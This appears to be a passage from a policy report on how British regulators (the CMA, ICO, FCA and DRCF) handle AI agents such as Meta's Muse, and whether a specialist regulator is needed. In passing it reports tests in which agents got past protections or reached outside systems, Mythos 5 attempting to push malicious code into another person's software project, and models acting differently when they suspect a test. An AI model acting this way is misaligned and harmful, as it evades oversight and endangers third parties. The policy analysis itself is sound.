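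Some agencies have become faster. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide many consumer cases and impose fines without going to court. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA had opened 20 investigations under the new system by mid-October 2026. In the preceding six months it had settled seven cases and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines. But a firm that settles usually stops disputing the facts, so these settlements do not show how quickly the CMA could prove how an AI agent works if the developer contested the case.

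### Meta's Muse comes to Britain

The fastest option is to intervene before a product arrives, as British regulators tried to do with Meta's personal agent Muse. *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes an agent that can compare prices, buy things, book trips and manage appointments. Its British partners include Sainsbury's, Argos, easyJet and Trainline. Muse already had more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada when *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reported the plans on 9 November.

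The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published eight months earlier, in March, states that a business is responsible for its agent's conduct just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. This is the stricter of the two theories of liability that the French and German competition agencies had compared. The CMA expects the business to test the agent before using it, keep a person checking its decisions, and correct problems quickly. Breaking consumer law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

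The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the guidance is not legally binding. The CMA suggests kinds of testing, including trials that compare two versions, but sets no number of tests, acceptable failure rate or period for keeping logs. A company could run 50 easy tests and believe it had followed the guidance, and an outside examiner would have trouble showing that it had not.

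In talks with Meta before Muse launched, the CMA asked the company to reflect customers' statutory rights in its terms and conditions and to offer the agent in a way that complies with consumer law. Radar Digital notes that the CMA did not say which clauses Meta then changed and did not formally approve Muse.

The CMA will now watch how Meta presents the agent and how it works in practice. It wants customers to know the possible consequences of giving an agent more access or more freedom to act, and to be able to change their minds easily. The terms, the advertising and the agent's behaviour should all match. The CMA's online form for public reports will help with faults that people notice, but customers will probably not report faults that are hard to notice, such as an agent slightly overpaying for a printer.

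The CMA's account of the talks includes no test of Muse, although millions of people in North America were already using it and there was something to test. According to Radar Digital, Meta says that important actions such as purchases and emails need the user's authorisation first. An examiner could check that claim with test accounts and a few hundred instructions, some of them awkward. For example, she might ask the agent to reorder last week's groceries when one item has doubled in price, and see whether it treats the old approval as permission for the new total.

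The CMA can still do this with its own accounts, and it can demand Meta's records if it opens a case. But it could not order Meta to run the experiment in an ordinary consumer case, because Parliament has not extended its testing power to such cases.

### Three other regulators and one agent

Other regulators dealt with other parts of the same product. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that it had explained to Meta before the launch what the company's duties were, in particular that people must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting, which lets the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and the feedback as the product develops.

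A voluntary scheme with the ICO is worth more than one with AISI because the ICO also has compulsory powers. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it can serve an assessment notice requiring a firm to let officials onto its premises and show them how it handles personal data. Meta knows this, so it has less to gain from sending reports with little detail. However, the public has no details of what Meta must report or how often.

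The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, warned on the day Meta launched Muse in Britain that a company cannot escape financial rules by calling itself a technology provider (The News International, *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight*, 2026). A company whose agent gives financial advice or makes payments has to check whether those rules apply to it.

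These three regulators and Ofcom, which regulates communications, had prepared together through the DRCF. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out on 30 October how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November, the DRCF members wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers, describing their joint work and what they expect from firms that bring such agents to market. They complained that some firms had not engaged early or openly, which shows the limit of this approach. Regulators can influence a launch only if they hear about it, and the CMA's talks with Meta began after the company chose to tell the CMA about its plans.

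### Building on the agencies that exist

Supporters of the existing regulators can point out that these bodies already have powers, courts that are familiar with them, and staff who are used to firms that are reluctant to answer questions. In January 2026 the British government chose to rely on existing regulators. *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, by Kendall and Kyle, asked 19 regulators each to publish a plan for AI and report on it every year.

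Some of these regulators have already dealt with the largest developers. According to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, the ICO announced in October that ten of them had changed their data practices or promised to. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, reports that the ICO had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's own AI testers at AISI about tests in which agents got past protections or reached outside systems. The ICO has legal powers, but Neely stresses that these were enquiries, with no penalties and no findings of a breach.

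The other argument is about industry knowledge. The OECD cites the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who argues that a single AI regulator may make little sense because the problems differ so much between markets. The age limit on data in the RealPage settlement is an example, because an expert on neural networks would have had no reason to know how long American leases last.

Each agency sees only the part of an agent that falls under its own law, which creates both overlaps and gaps. One request to book a holiday could involve a misleading offer, a payment and a mailbox full of personal data, so three regulators might each demand the same log. According to Wiggin, businesses told the DRCF that they want common standards across these regimes. Loosemore complains that no senior person in government has published a position on agents that use public services for citizens, and none of the four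 regulators treats the subject as a priority. When Mythos 5 tried to push malicious code into a stranger's software project, a competition and consumer agency would have had little to investigate, because the attempt didn't involve misleading customers or fixing prices.

### The case for a specialist body

A specialist body could cover such incidents and concentrate scarce skills. Testing an agent well requires secure computers, realistic scenarios and people who know how models behave when they suspect a test. Having 19 regulators each build all of that would be wasteful, and most would not manage it. A specialist could also use the same scenario to test many models, as AISI did.

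In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), human rights groups and academics asked the prime minister for an AI law that would guarantee an independent oversight body with enough capacity, power and resources. They complained that the government had missed its 14 November deadline to answer a parliamentary committee's report on the subject.

A new regulator would start without case law or experience of hostile firms, and might spend its first years defending its powers in court. New York's law will not take effect until about a year after the governor signed it. A regulator that deals with only a few developers may also grow too close to them, especially if it needs their goodwill to see the next model.

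The OECD mentions another option, a central team of experts that serves many regulators. Singapore's government has a pool of data scientists and software engineers who support its departments in this way. In Britain, the CMA could demand the logs and the old version of an agent, and AISI could design and run the tests. Together they would have both the legal power and the testing expertise, which neither has alone, and this would take less new law than creating a new regulator. Parliament would have to let the CMA pass confidential material to AISI, and would ideally also extend the CMA's power to order tests to consumer cases.

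It would also change AISI's relationship with developers. They now give it early access partly because it cannot punish them. If its staff collected evidence for fines, a careful company would show them less, and Parliament would then have to make that access compulsory too. The European AI Office has legal powers and can appoint outside testers, so the EU has less need to join two bodies. The Office's difficulty is hiring, because developers also want to employ the people who can test a new model.
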